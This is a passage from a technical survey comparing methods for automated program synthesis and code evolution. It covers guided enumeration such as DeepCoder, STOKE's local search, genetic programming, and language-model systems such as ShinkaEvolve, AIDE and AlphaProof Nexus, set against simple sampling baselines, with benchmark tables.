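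Poorly tuned baselines remain a problem even for small refinements. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) retested a new way of setting Muon's weight decay. Tuning the ordinary method equally carefully eliminated about 90% of the reported gain in small models. The remaining gain was consistent and grew with model size, from about 10% to 21% of the reported gain, so better tuning did not explain all of it.

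The best optimizer can also depend on whether training is measured in steps, data or time. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025), SOAP and Muon finished with an 18% lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps. But each pass through the data took 1.72 times as long with SOAP and 1.45 times as long with Muon, so their advantage was much smaller for equal running time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison with equal data. In comparisons by training time, Muon still did better on image models, but AdamW did better on language models.

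## Program synthesis from examples, with and without a learned guide

AutoML-Zero scored its programs by accuracy, so evolution could build on programs that were only partly right. In many programming problems, a search has much less to build on. In program synthesis from input-output examples, a user supplies a few inputs with their desired outputs, and a system must find a program that produces the right output for every input. One example might pair a list of twelve numbers with the output −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. A matching program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by four and sorts them in descending order. Testing a program takes microseconds, but there are usually far too many to test them all.

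### Counting programs

The simplest method is enumeration, which tries every program in a fixed order. If a program has four steps and each step can be any of 30 functions, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 possible programs. Suppose a guide correctly predicts from the examples that the program uses only functions from a certain set of ten. That leaves 10⁴ = 10,000 programs, an 81-fold reduction. Because the guide cuts the choices at each step from 30 to 10, the reduction triples with every extra step and reaches 59,049-fold for a ten-step program.

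If the guide wrongly excludes a necessary function, the problem becomes unsolvable, so a practical system must be able to widen its search when the guide's first suggestions fail.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) makes a similar argument for random sampling. If a program is a string of *L* symbols from an alphabet of size *A*, uniform sampling needs *A*^*L* draws on average to hit one particular program. A language model that writes a good enough program with probability *p* needs 1/*p* draws on average, whatever the program's length. This is far fewer draws when the model was trained on similar programs, but the advantage disappears if *p* is close to zero.

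### DeepCoder

In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network as such a guide. Their programs are short sequences of operations, such as sorting, summing or filtering, on whole numbers and lists. They generated many of these programs, ran them to produce examples, and trained the network to estimate, from a program's examples, the probability that the program contains each of 34 components. The network does not predict the components' order or write the program.

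An existing search method then uses these probabilities. Depth-first search fixes the first step and tries every way of completing the program before changing that step. With the probabilities, it tries the more likely functions first. A second method, "sort and add", searches only programs made from the most probable functions. If it finds no solution, it adds the next most probable function and starts again.

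Restarting the search wastes less time than one might expect. In an example from Balog and colleagues, a program needs six functions, and the set must grow to 11 to include them all. If search time is proportional to the number of possible sequences, finding a five-step program takes about 380,000 trials over all 11 passes. Searching with all 34 components would take up to 45 million.

The table gives the speed-ups from *DeepCoder* (2016), measured by the time per problem each method needed to solve a given share of the test problems. λ² combines enumeration with logical deduction, and Sketch uses a constraint solver. A ">" marks a lower limit, where the search without the network ran out of time.

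| Search method | Program length | 20% solved | 40% solved | 60% solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 3 | 15.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Sort and add | 3 | 62.2 | 54.6 | 31.5 |
| λ² | 3 | 80.4 | 94.6 | 6.2 |
| Sketch | 3 | >467 | >2.2 | – |
| Depth-first | 5 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Sort and add | 5 | 907 | >37 | >2 |
| λ² | 5 | 9.6 | – | – |

The baseline ordered functions by how common they were across all programs, so it was not completely blind. The speed-ups therefore measure only what the network learned from each problem's examples.

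The 907-fold speed-up mostly reflects a slow baseline. Without the network, sort and add took 8,181 seconds to solve 20% of the five-step problems, while depth-first search took 163. With the network, sort and add took nine seconds, so the best guided method was about 18 times as fast as the best unguided one. That advantage fell to 11 times for solving 40% of the problems and 2.6 times for 60%. For three-step programs, the corresponding factors are 32, 21 and 12.

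The network helped less with longer programs, although the counting argument implies the opposite. One reason may be that Balog and colleagues trained the network they used in the five-step test only on programs of up to four steps. The gain also shrank as the share of solved problems rose, probably because the remaining problems were those where the network had given a necessary function a low probability.

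The network runs only once per problem, so it does not slow down a search that tests about three million programs per second. Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write whole programs directly, but this network matched the other methods only on programs of one or two steps. Even the guided search could solve only the simplest problems from programming competitions.

### Local search and partial credit

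Blind local search has a different problem with programs. One wrong token, such as "minimum" in place of "maximum", can make every output wrong. If the score records only whether a program is correct, a program with one mistake scores no better than a random one, so the score can't guide hill climbing toward a correct program.

Partial credit can make blind search much faster, as it did for AutoML-Zero. If each correct function in the four-step example raised the score on its own, a search that changed one random function at a time would need about 250 trials on average. Even a guide that perfectly picked out the right ten functions would leave 10,000 possible programs.

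STOKE, a system for speeding up machine code, shows how much the score matters in practice. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes how it searches for the fastest sequence of processor instructions that does the same job as a given one. STOKE repeatedly makes one of four random edits: it changes an instruction's operation, changes one of its operands, swaps two instructions, or replaces or deletes a whole instruction.

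STOKE keeps every edit that lowers the cost. If an edit raises the cost by Δ, STOKE keeps it with probability e^(−0.1Δ), so it accepts an increase of 10 about 37% of the time and an increase of 50 less than 1% of the time. Accepting some harmful edits lets the search leave a local optimum.

When STOKE builds a program from random instructions, it scores each candidate by counting the wrong bits in its outputs on a set of test inputs. The first version of this score checked only the registers (the processor's small storage slots) where the answer belonged. An improved version also gave credit, less a small penalty, for correct values in the wrong register. In the time the search with the improved score took to find a correct program, the search with the first score did only slightly better than random search. Both used the same edits and acceptance rule, so nearly all of local search's advantage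 here came from the improved score.

The test program was a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL. STOKE reduced 116 lines of unoptimized code to 11 instructions. The result ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler with full optimization, and slightly faster than an expert's version. An earlier enumerative system had handled programs of up to 12 instructions, but only by using 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, while STOKE used a large subset of nearly 400.

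Schkufza and colleagues explain that the search works when it can discover a correct program piece by piece. It failed to build programs from scratch for three bit-manipulation problems where a completely wrong program can score almost as well as a correct one. One of these problems was rounding a number up to the next power of two. The answer always has a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong on each test, but it contains nothing useful to build on.

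Local search can also get stuck near a working program. When STOKE started from the compiler's unoptimized code, it usually found the small improvements that an optimizing compiler makes, but rarely matched expert code. The expert's version of the multiplication routine used a different algorithm. To reach it by small edits, STOKE would have had to build the new algorithm next to the old one while the program's score kept getting worse. Starting from random instructions avoided this problem.

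Genetic programming applies evolutionary search to programs, often combining parts of two parents. How it scores programs matters just as much. Selecting parents by their errors on individual examples, rather than by their total error, preserves programs that handle one kind of case well. But evolution can waste many trials on programs that look different but behave identically. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues, 2024) enumerated every distinct formula in a small search space and compared genetic programming with random search over that list. Genetic programming explored only a small fraction of the distinct formulas and kept testing equivalents of ones it had already tried. *Genetic Algorithms for Searching a Matrix of Metagrammars for Synthesis* (2023) reports that genetic algorithms typically do worse than enumeration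 on synthesis problems with formal specifications.

### Language models against genetic programming

Language models can now write the whole program. Early comparisons with genetic programming favoured them, but the models were given a written description of the task, while genetic programming received only examples. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) instead gave both methods the same 200 examples. They ran PushGP, a genetic programming system, and GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, 100 times on each of 25 tasks. A task counted as solved if at least one run produced a program that passed every training and test example.

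| Method | Tasks solved | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples only | 17 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 15 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, description only | 13 | 44% |
| GPT-4o, description and examples | 18 | 54% |

When both methods had only examples, PushGP solved more tasks, but GPT-4o was more likely to succeed on a single attempt (the last column averages the published success rates over all 25 tasks). GPT-4o found the greatest common divisor in 95 of 100 attempts, compared with 14 for PushGP, while on a task about fuel costs PushGP succeeded 56 times and GPT-4o twice. GPT-4o succeeded every time when given a description of the fuel task, so its difficulty had been inferring the rule from examples rather than writing the code.

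Hernandez and colleagues gave PushGP and GPT-4o the same number of attempts, but not the same amount of computation. One PushGP run could test up to 1.2 million programs, while each GPT-4o attempt produced one. But GPT-4o's training had already used vast amounts of computation and existing code.

### Language models against symbolic tools

*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared language models with specialized symbolic tools under equal time limits of 10 or 15 minutes per problem. The problems had formal requirements and sometimes examples. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem. Qwen, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could keep trying until time ran out but received no feedback on its mistakes.

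| Problem type | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that must follow a grammar | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Controllers specified in temporal logic | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |

The tool for recursive functions enumerates candidate programs, so its trials can be compared directly with Qwen's. On the problems each solved, the enumerator tested a median of 173 candidates and Qwen a median of one. But Qwen was only about four times as fast, averaging 9 seconds against 39, and it ran on a powerful GPU while the enumerator used an ordinary processor. Qwen therefore reduced computation by much less than it reduced the number of trials.

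Qwen's failures show that repeated sampling can keep producing the same answers. On one recursive-function problem it produced 516 answers, only two of them distinct. An enumerator never tests the same program twice and would eventually reach the right one, although it might take far too long.

Larger models have widened the range of problems that synthesis can handle. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) found that ten language models solved 52.6% of homework problems on average, while the enumerative tool BURST solved 11.3%.

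### Language models as guides

A language model can also replace DeepCoder's network. Querying it about every step of every candidate program would be far too slow, so *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) uses it to generate a small number of complete programs before the search begins. Many of these are wrong or break the rules of the required language, but they still contain useful pieces. Narcissus records which functions they use and in what contexts, then scores each possible step of a new program by how well it fits that pattern.

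Hinnerichs and colleagues compared Narcissus with unguided enumeration and with a simpler guide that counts only how often the model's programs use each function. Each search was limited to a million programs or 300 seconds. Programs for the bit-vector tasks manipulate binary numbers, while those for ARC, a set of visual puzzles, transform coloured grids.

| Guide | Bit-vector tasks solved (of 587) | ARC tasks solved (of 100) |
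|---|---|---|
| None | 302 | 4 |
| Function frequencies | 57 or 102 | 10 or 12 |
| Narcissus | 350 | 40 |

The first figure for function frequencies comes from genetic search and the second from enumeration. Guiding the search by function frequencies did much worse than using no guide on the bit-vector tasks, where the language model's own programs solved only 1% of problems. The guide gave such low probabilities to functions the model had not used that the search almost never reached them. Narcissus gives every function a minimum score, so a bad suggestion delays the solution but doesn't rule it out.

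On ARC, the language model's valid programs solved 13 tasks without any search, and Narcissus solved three times as many. On list problems of the type DeepCoder used, Narcissus solved about 33 tasks on average, compared with 10 for unguided enumeration. A good search could also make up for a weaker model. On text-manipulation tasks, Narcissus with programs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 47%, while GPT-4o's programs alone solved 31%.

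Feedback during the search can also help. Pereira (2026) notes in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* that a score alone does not show why a program failed. Pereira's method stops at the first failure and gives the language model the exact case that caused it. On average, it needed a seventh as many programs as the best earlier method for generating them.

Blind changes can still improve on what a language model writes. In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a pool of programs from a language model solved two of 60 tasks from a harder version of ARC. Genetic search starting from the same pool raised the total to six, and the four new solutions took 22 to 80 generations. Three other programs reproduced every training example but failed the test, so fitting the examples did not guarantee the right rule. The genetic search also used extra computation, and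 drawing more programs from the language model might have achieved some of the same gain.

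## Language models that evolve code, against repeated sampling

In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score well. Because the model was trained on a lot of code, its changes are much better informed than the random ones in AutoML-Zero or genetic programming. But this training also strengthens random search, in which a researcher samples many complete programs from the same model and keeps the best. Comparing the two methods shows how much selection adds, since both use the same model. In several careful comparisons it added little, though it seems to help more on hard problems and when improvements build on one another.

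### One cycle of code evolution

According to *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's 2023 system FunSearch was the first to show that evolutionary search with a language model could find solutions better than human ones. FunSearch evolved a single function inside a fixed program, while its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve entire codebases. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to explore many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, to make more insightful suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025). The user normally supplies the scoring function, so these systems work only on problems where a program can evaluate the answers.

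AlphaEvolve is closed source, so outside researchers usually test open alternatives. One of these is ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe in detail. One cycle works as follows:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of programs that have already run. The archive consists of several separate populations, called islands, which only occasionally exchange programs. This stops one early success from taking over the whole search.
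2. Write a prompt that contains the parent, its score, any feedback from the scoring function and a few other programs, some of them high-scoring and some random.
3. Pick one of several language models and ask it to edit part of the parent, rewrite it completely or combine it with another program.
4. Compare the new program with the others on the island. If it is nearly identical to one of them, ask a language model whether the difference is meaningful, and discard the program if not.
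5. Run the new program, score it and add it to the archive.

ShinkaEvolve also learns which language models produce the largest improvements and uses those more often. Every few cycles, a language model summarizes what has worked and adds its advice to later prompts.

The rule for choosing a parent balances good scores against novelty. A program with score *F* that already has *N* offspring gets the weight

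σ(λ(*F* − *F*ₘ)) / (1 + *N*), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *F*ₘ is the median score and λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. A program with the median score and no offspring has a weight of 0.5. One that scores far above the median but already has three offspring has a weight of about 0.25, so it is half as likely as the first to become the next parent. Hill climbing would instead always choose the highest-scoring program.

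### Two simple baselines

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether the complexity of code-evolution systems is necessary. Risi works at Sakana AI, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, so the paper did not come from a rival group.

The first baseline, independent sampling, gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. This is random search, except that the candidates come from a model that can program.

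The other baseline, conditioned sampling, starts with a batch of 20 independent programs. For each program in the next batch, it adds three programs from the previous batch to the prompt, along with their scores. It picks these three at random from the programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. After ten batches it restarts from scratch. The language model can therefore learn from earlier attempts, but the search does not select the better ones.

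The first baseline has no settings of its own and the second has three, while ShinkaEvolve has dozens. Gideoni and colleagues compared both baselines with existing systems on mathematical problems, agent designs, optimization tasks and machine learning competitions.

### Nine mathematical problems

The mathematical problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper. In each one, a better solution proves a tighter bound on some quantity. For example, the circle-packing problem is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so as to maximize the sum of their radii. A candidate program can run for up to five minutes, so it can do its own numerical search before returning an answer.

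Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 language models, enough for 500 to 800 cycles of ShinkaEvolve. All methods used the same prompts, which contained very little mathematical advice. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive with the baselines at its defaults.

| Problem (better direction) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve, as published |
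|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
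| Ratio of distances between 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve therefore has some advantage over independent sampling here, but none over conditioned sampling. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run because of the cost, so a second run could have changed several of these results.

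The baselines also took only one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can test many programs at once.

AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so its results are not a fair comparison, but they do show that the other methods had room to improve. The kissing problem is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible so that they all touch a central one. Mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592, but none of the three methods got past 438. Language models often build an arrangement from scratch for this problem instead of extending a known one.

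### A better formulation of the problem

Gideoni and colleagues found that changing the search space improved results more than changing the search method. Their main example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform (a description of the function as a mixture of waves). Under certain conditions, if the function is non-negative beyond a distance *A* from zero and its transform is non-negative beyond a distance *B*, the product *AB* must be at least some positive constant. The product for any suitable function is therefore an upper bound on that constant, and a smaller product gives a tighter bound.

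Earlier mathematicians had looked for such functions in the form

*f*(*x*) = Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) *x*) e^(−π*x*²),

where the H₄ₙ are a standard family called Hermite polynomials. They used only the terms from α₀ to α₃, which gave a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept this formulation and lowered the bound to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines found the same value.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed terms up to α₇ and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, roughly twenty times the improvement from search under the old one.

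Shrinking the search space had the reverse effect. With each circle's radius limited to 0.1, all three methods scored 2.514 on circle packing, well below the 2.636 possible without the limit.

This resembles the results from architecture search, where the hand-designed space often mattered more than the method that searched it. People created the new formulation through directed design. None of the code-evolution systems could have produced it, because they keep the problem's formulation fixed.

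Gideoni and colleagues suggest that, with enough budget, all methods would probably reach the same limit in a given search space. The results on the uncertainty inequality are weak evidence for this, because almost any method can easily search over a few coefficients. On the second autocorrelation inequality, where solutions can have any number of adjustable values, ShinkaEvolve was well ahead of both baselines with a budget of $20.

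### Expert hints in the prompt

A prompt can also make a search method look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, advice to use circles of different sizes with larger ones near the centre, and the name of a suitable optimization routine. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

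Six runs are too few to measure the effect precisely. All three runs with hints succeeded, as did one of the three without, but a split this favorable to hints would occur by chance one time in five if hints made no difference. Still, the risk to published comparisons is clear, because researchers often compare systems that used different prompts.

The same hints made both baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the ShinkaEvolve team wrote the hints to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tended to make. In an earlier version of the work, Gideoni and colleagues gave independent sampling a function that calculates the largest possible radii for a given set of centres, which helped it find ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples. Giving every method the same hints therefore doesn't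 always make a comparison fair.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) is a larger study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. As Gideoni and colleagues note, it also reports that a good formulation, or telling the system about a relevant theorem, can determine whether the system improves a bound or gets stuck.

Some systems collect this knowledge automatically. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested code evolution with and without a step that looks up outside research. The step raised the best score on a different version of circle packing from 2.735 to 2.981, and the score on predicting molecular properties from 0.797 to 0.815.

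### Agent designs that won by luck

Code evolution can also design agents, meaning programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. Gideoni and colleagues compared agent designs on questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each agent could call GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, up to ten times per question.

They tested independent sampling, ShinkaEvolve and an earlier system named ADAS. Each search scored its designs on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each question, and kept the highest-scoring design. The final test used the 2025 questions. For comparison, they tried a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

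All the searches picked designs that did worse than majority voting on the 2025 questions. The accuracy of these designs fell by more than ten percentage points from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions, while the accuracy of majority voting fell by about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that would have affected majority voting too.

Evaluation noise explains much of the rest, as it did in architecture search. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of an accuracy score to half a point would take more than 60 attempts per question. With three attempts, the standard deviation is at least 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good designs would then score about five points above its true accuracy, which is roughly the size of the extra drop.

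Lange and colleagues reported that ShinkaEvolve's design clearly beat majority voting and also did well on the 2025 questions. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the designs with ten attempts per question, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating the design from independent sampling in any given run.

Testing every design 20 times as thoroughly would cost too much, since one evaluation typically costs between $1 and $10. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend testing all designs briefly and then retesting the best 20% more carefully, which costs about half as much as testing all of them carefully. With this change and a selection rule less sensitive to outliers, independent sampling found a better design than before, but it was only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which requires no search.

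### Optimization tasks

ALE-Bench collects programming contests on hard optimization problems, where programs compete to find good solutions rather than exact ones. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method a budget of 50 programs for each of ten ALE-Bench tasks. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten.

They offer two possible explanations. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits only part of a program, so with just 50 attempts it may change too little. It also builds each program on earlier ones, which can commit it to a poor approach. Lange and colleagues had noticed something similar in their own ALE-Bench experiment. ShinkaEvolve started from strong existing programs and improved them by about 2.3% on average, but it often stayed close to the original approach.

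### Machine learning competitions

MLE-bench is a benchmark of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate models. AIDE, one of the best-known agents for such tasks, drafts several solutions, then repeatedly uses a language model to improve the highest-scoring one or fix one that crashed. This is close to hill climbing, but with informed changes.

Gideoni and colleagues gave AIDE and the two baselines 24 hours and one GPU for each of ten competitions. Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE in six competitions, and independent sampling did so in two. AIDE and conditioned sampling would each have won medals in five competitions, and independent sampling would have won medals in three.

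Programs for these competitions almost never worked on the first try, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging loop to both baselines. Error messages clearly helped, and seeing earlier programs probably did too. The results give no evidence that always building on the best program, as AIDE does, worked better than building on random ones.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion by dividing such agents into a search policy and a set of operators. The search policy decides which earlier solution to work on next. The operators are the instructions for changing it, such as "draft", "debug" and "improve", together with the rules for what information the language model receives.

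Toledo and colleagues kept AIDE's operators but replaced its greedy search with a more sophisticated policy, either evolutionary search or Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against those it has rarely tried. They found that the operators, not the search policy, were limiting AIDE's performance.

They then wrote new operators. When drafting or improving a solution, the language model was now shown only earlier attempts that started from the same point, which encouraged variety. When debugging, it was shown the full history of attempted fixes, so that it would not keep making and undoing the same change. The prompts asked for simple solutions at first and more complex ones later. The best combination of these operators with a search policy won medals in 47.7% of attempts on 22 competitions, compared with 39.6% for the previous best agent. Better search policies helped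 only once the operators were good enough.

Measurement again mattered as much as search. An agent has to choose its final solution by validation score because the test score is hidden. Choosing by test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search policy, which is at least as much as the gain from the new operators and policies combined.

*MARS* (2026) includes a later comparison of AIDE with AIRA-dojo, Toledo and colleagues' system. Each agent ran with the same two language models. The last column of the table shows the medal rate divided by the share of attempts that produced a valid submission.

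| Agent | Language model | Valid submissions | Medals | Medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.9% | 15.6% | 23% |
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 20.0% | 24% |
| AIDE | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 17.8% | 32% |
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.8% | 31.1% | 32% |

With Gemini 3 Pro, AIRA-dojo won medals nearly twice as often as AIDE, but the two did equally well when they submitted something valid. AIRA-dojo's lead therefore seems to come mostly from producing valid submissions more often. The lead could also reflect better solutions if AIDE failed mainly in competitions where a medal was unlikely.

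More search time also adds little for the strongest agents. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a newer version of the system, reports an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours. The strongest competing agent averaged 72.7%.

Differences between agents can be hard to measure outside Kaggle. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compared seven agents, including versions of AIDE, AIRA and the open-source code-evolution system OpenEvolve, on 18 machine learning research tasks. The gaps between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

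### Tests in which selection helped

Lange and colleagues tested parts of ShinkaEvolve separately on circle packing. They compared its usual way of choosing parents with hill climbing and with a best-of-*N* baseline that always changed the initial program and gave the model no feedback. Best-of-*N* improved most slowly. Hill climbing started well but soon plateaued, while the usual method kept improving and finished ahead. Discarding near-copies also helped substantially.

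This best-of-*N* baseline is weaker than the independent sampling that Gideoni and colleagues ran, because every candidate had to be a single modification of the same simple starting program, whereas they asked for a complete program each time. The experiment is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps when each step is a limited edit. The comparison with hill climbing is more informative about selection, because both methods build on earlier programs and differ only in how they choose the parent.

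Assumpção and colleagues removed parts of their system, CodeEvolve, and concluded that its best results depended on several components working together. CodeEvolve also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. Some designs for code evolution can therefore be better than others, but comparing these systems with each other does not show whether any of them beats conditioned sampling.

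*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for evolution, which it applies to research ideas. In this system, a language model proposes ideas for improving another model's training, then turns each idea into code. The system trains a model with that code to measure the result.

One of their tasks was to train a 124-million-parameter language model to the lowest possible loss in 25 minutes. The search began with 80 independent ideas. In each later round, the language model generating ideas combined and varied those that had beaten the baseline, and proposed new ones that differed from a random selection of earlier ideas. New ideas made up half of the second round and a smaller share after that.

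Si and colleagues compared three rounds of this evolutionary search with the best of 80, 160 and 240 independent ideas, using GPT-5 for both. The two methods were about equal after the first 80 ideas, as expected, because the evolutionary search had not yet used any results. It was clearly ahead after 160 and 240.

The likely reason is that improvements to a training script can add up, and an independent sample would have to propose all of them at once. The best idea on this task, from a longer search with Claude Opus 4.5, combined several changes to the architecture with new hyperparameters and an average of the model's weights from different points in training. It cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes.

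Si and colleagues did not test conditioned sampling, which could also have combined earlier ideas. Their result shows that feedback from real training runs is valuable, but it does not show how much of the gain came from selecting the better ideas. They also compared the methods with only one language model on one task.

The search kept improving over more rounds only with Opus. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it soon stopped making much progress, although it was not close to the limit. The best human solution to the training task took 2.1 minutes.

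Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller language model to propose ideas that scored well. Training raised the average score of its ideas but not the best score. By the end, 119 of every 128 ideas were versions of the same two simple changes, compared with 51 at the start. A search for new designs depends on its best candidates, so a higher average from repeating safe ideas is of little use.

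### Mathematical proofs at larger budgets

Most experiments by Gideoni and colleagues cost tens of dollars. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison at hundreds of dollars per problem. The paper's system, AlphaProof Nexus, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step.

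The basic version runs several copies of a language model independently. Each copy writes a proof, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again. The full version adds an evolving archive of partial proofs that all copies share, and it can send smaller steps to AlphaProof, a specialized theorem prover.

A complete proof is either right or wrong, so evolution has no natural way to tell which partial proofs are promising. Tsoukalas and colleagues had another language model compare partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, then turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, like those used to rank chess players. The ratings give the search the partial credit that made local search effective in program synthesis, but they are only as reliable as the model's judgement.

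The full version solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic version on those nine and were surprised that it solved them all. On two of the harder problems, numbers 125 and 138, the full version cost between a fifth and a half as much per proof as the simpler versions. On the others, it cost roughly twice as much.

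The comparison probably favours the full version, because Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the nine problems from its successes. The basic version might have solved some of the 344 problems that the full version could not. The full version could also use AlphaProof, so the savings on the hard problems do not come from evolution alone. On problem 125, adding only AlphaProof to the basic version made it more efficient.

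The language model mattered more than the search. When Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller Gemini models, the basic version solved none of the problems. They had chosen the full version because simple loops did poorly on competition problems with earlier models. They expect the full version's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve. *OEIS Open* (2026), a later project on conjectures about integer sequences, uses a deliberately simple agent with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports its remaining budget.

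### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In the experiments by Lange and by Si, evolution beat repeated sampling in which the model could not learn from earlier attempts. Conditioned sampling, which lets the model learn from them, did about as well as ShinkaEvolve and AIDE. A language model that sees several programs with their scores can judge which parts to keep, so the search algorithm may not need to make that choice. This fits the results of Toledo and colleagues, who gained more from changing what the model saw than from changing which solution it worked on.

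Evolution should also have a larger advantage over repeated sampling on research tasks like the one Si and colleagues used than on most of the mathematical problems. A training script has many parts that can be improved separately, so each round can add to the last. In circle packing, a single good program can run its own numerical search and reach a nearly optimal answer, which leaves little for later rounds to improve.

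A larger budget makes evolution more useful only if the problem is still unsolved after most of the money is spent. On an easy problem, a few independent attempts are enough, and evolution adds to the cost. When a single attempt rarely succeeds, saving partial progress can save more money than it costs, as it may have done on Erdős problems 125 and 138. Gideoni and colleagues cite the basic proof agent's success as evidence that their findings hold at larger budgets, which is fair for most of the nine problems but not for the hardest ones.

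Better language models solve more problems in a few attempts, which makes selection less necessary, but they may also make better use of earlier results. Among the three models that Si and colleagues tested, only Opus kept improving throughout the search.

In the proof experiments, evolution and AlphaProof together reduced the cost by a factor of two to five, even where evolution helped most. In AutoML-Zero, evolution beat random search by a factor of 23,000 on the hardest task. The two figures measure different things, but we would expect a gap this large if selection matters most when the changes are blind. A language model rules out most useless candidates before the search begins, so selection has far fewer left to remove.

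## Language-model agents and classical optimizers on the same training script

In the code-evolution experiments, every method used a language model to write its candidates. Classical optimizers have no knowledge of programming or neural networks, but they keep exact statistics on past trials. Since March 2026, researchers have compared them with language-model agents on a small training script called autoresearch. Classical optimizers won the first comparison, in which most of the agents ran on a mid-sized open model. Agents using stronger models have roughly matched classical optimizers at tuning a fixed list of settings, and have easily beaten them on goals that reward new code.

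### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch is a public code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent tries to improve the script that trains a small language model, in a repeated cycle:

1. Read the script and the record of earlier experiments, then edit the script.
2. Train the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. If the model's score improves, keep the edit and build on it. Otherwise, undo it.

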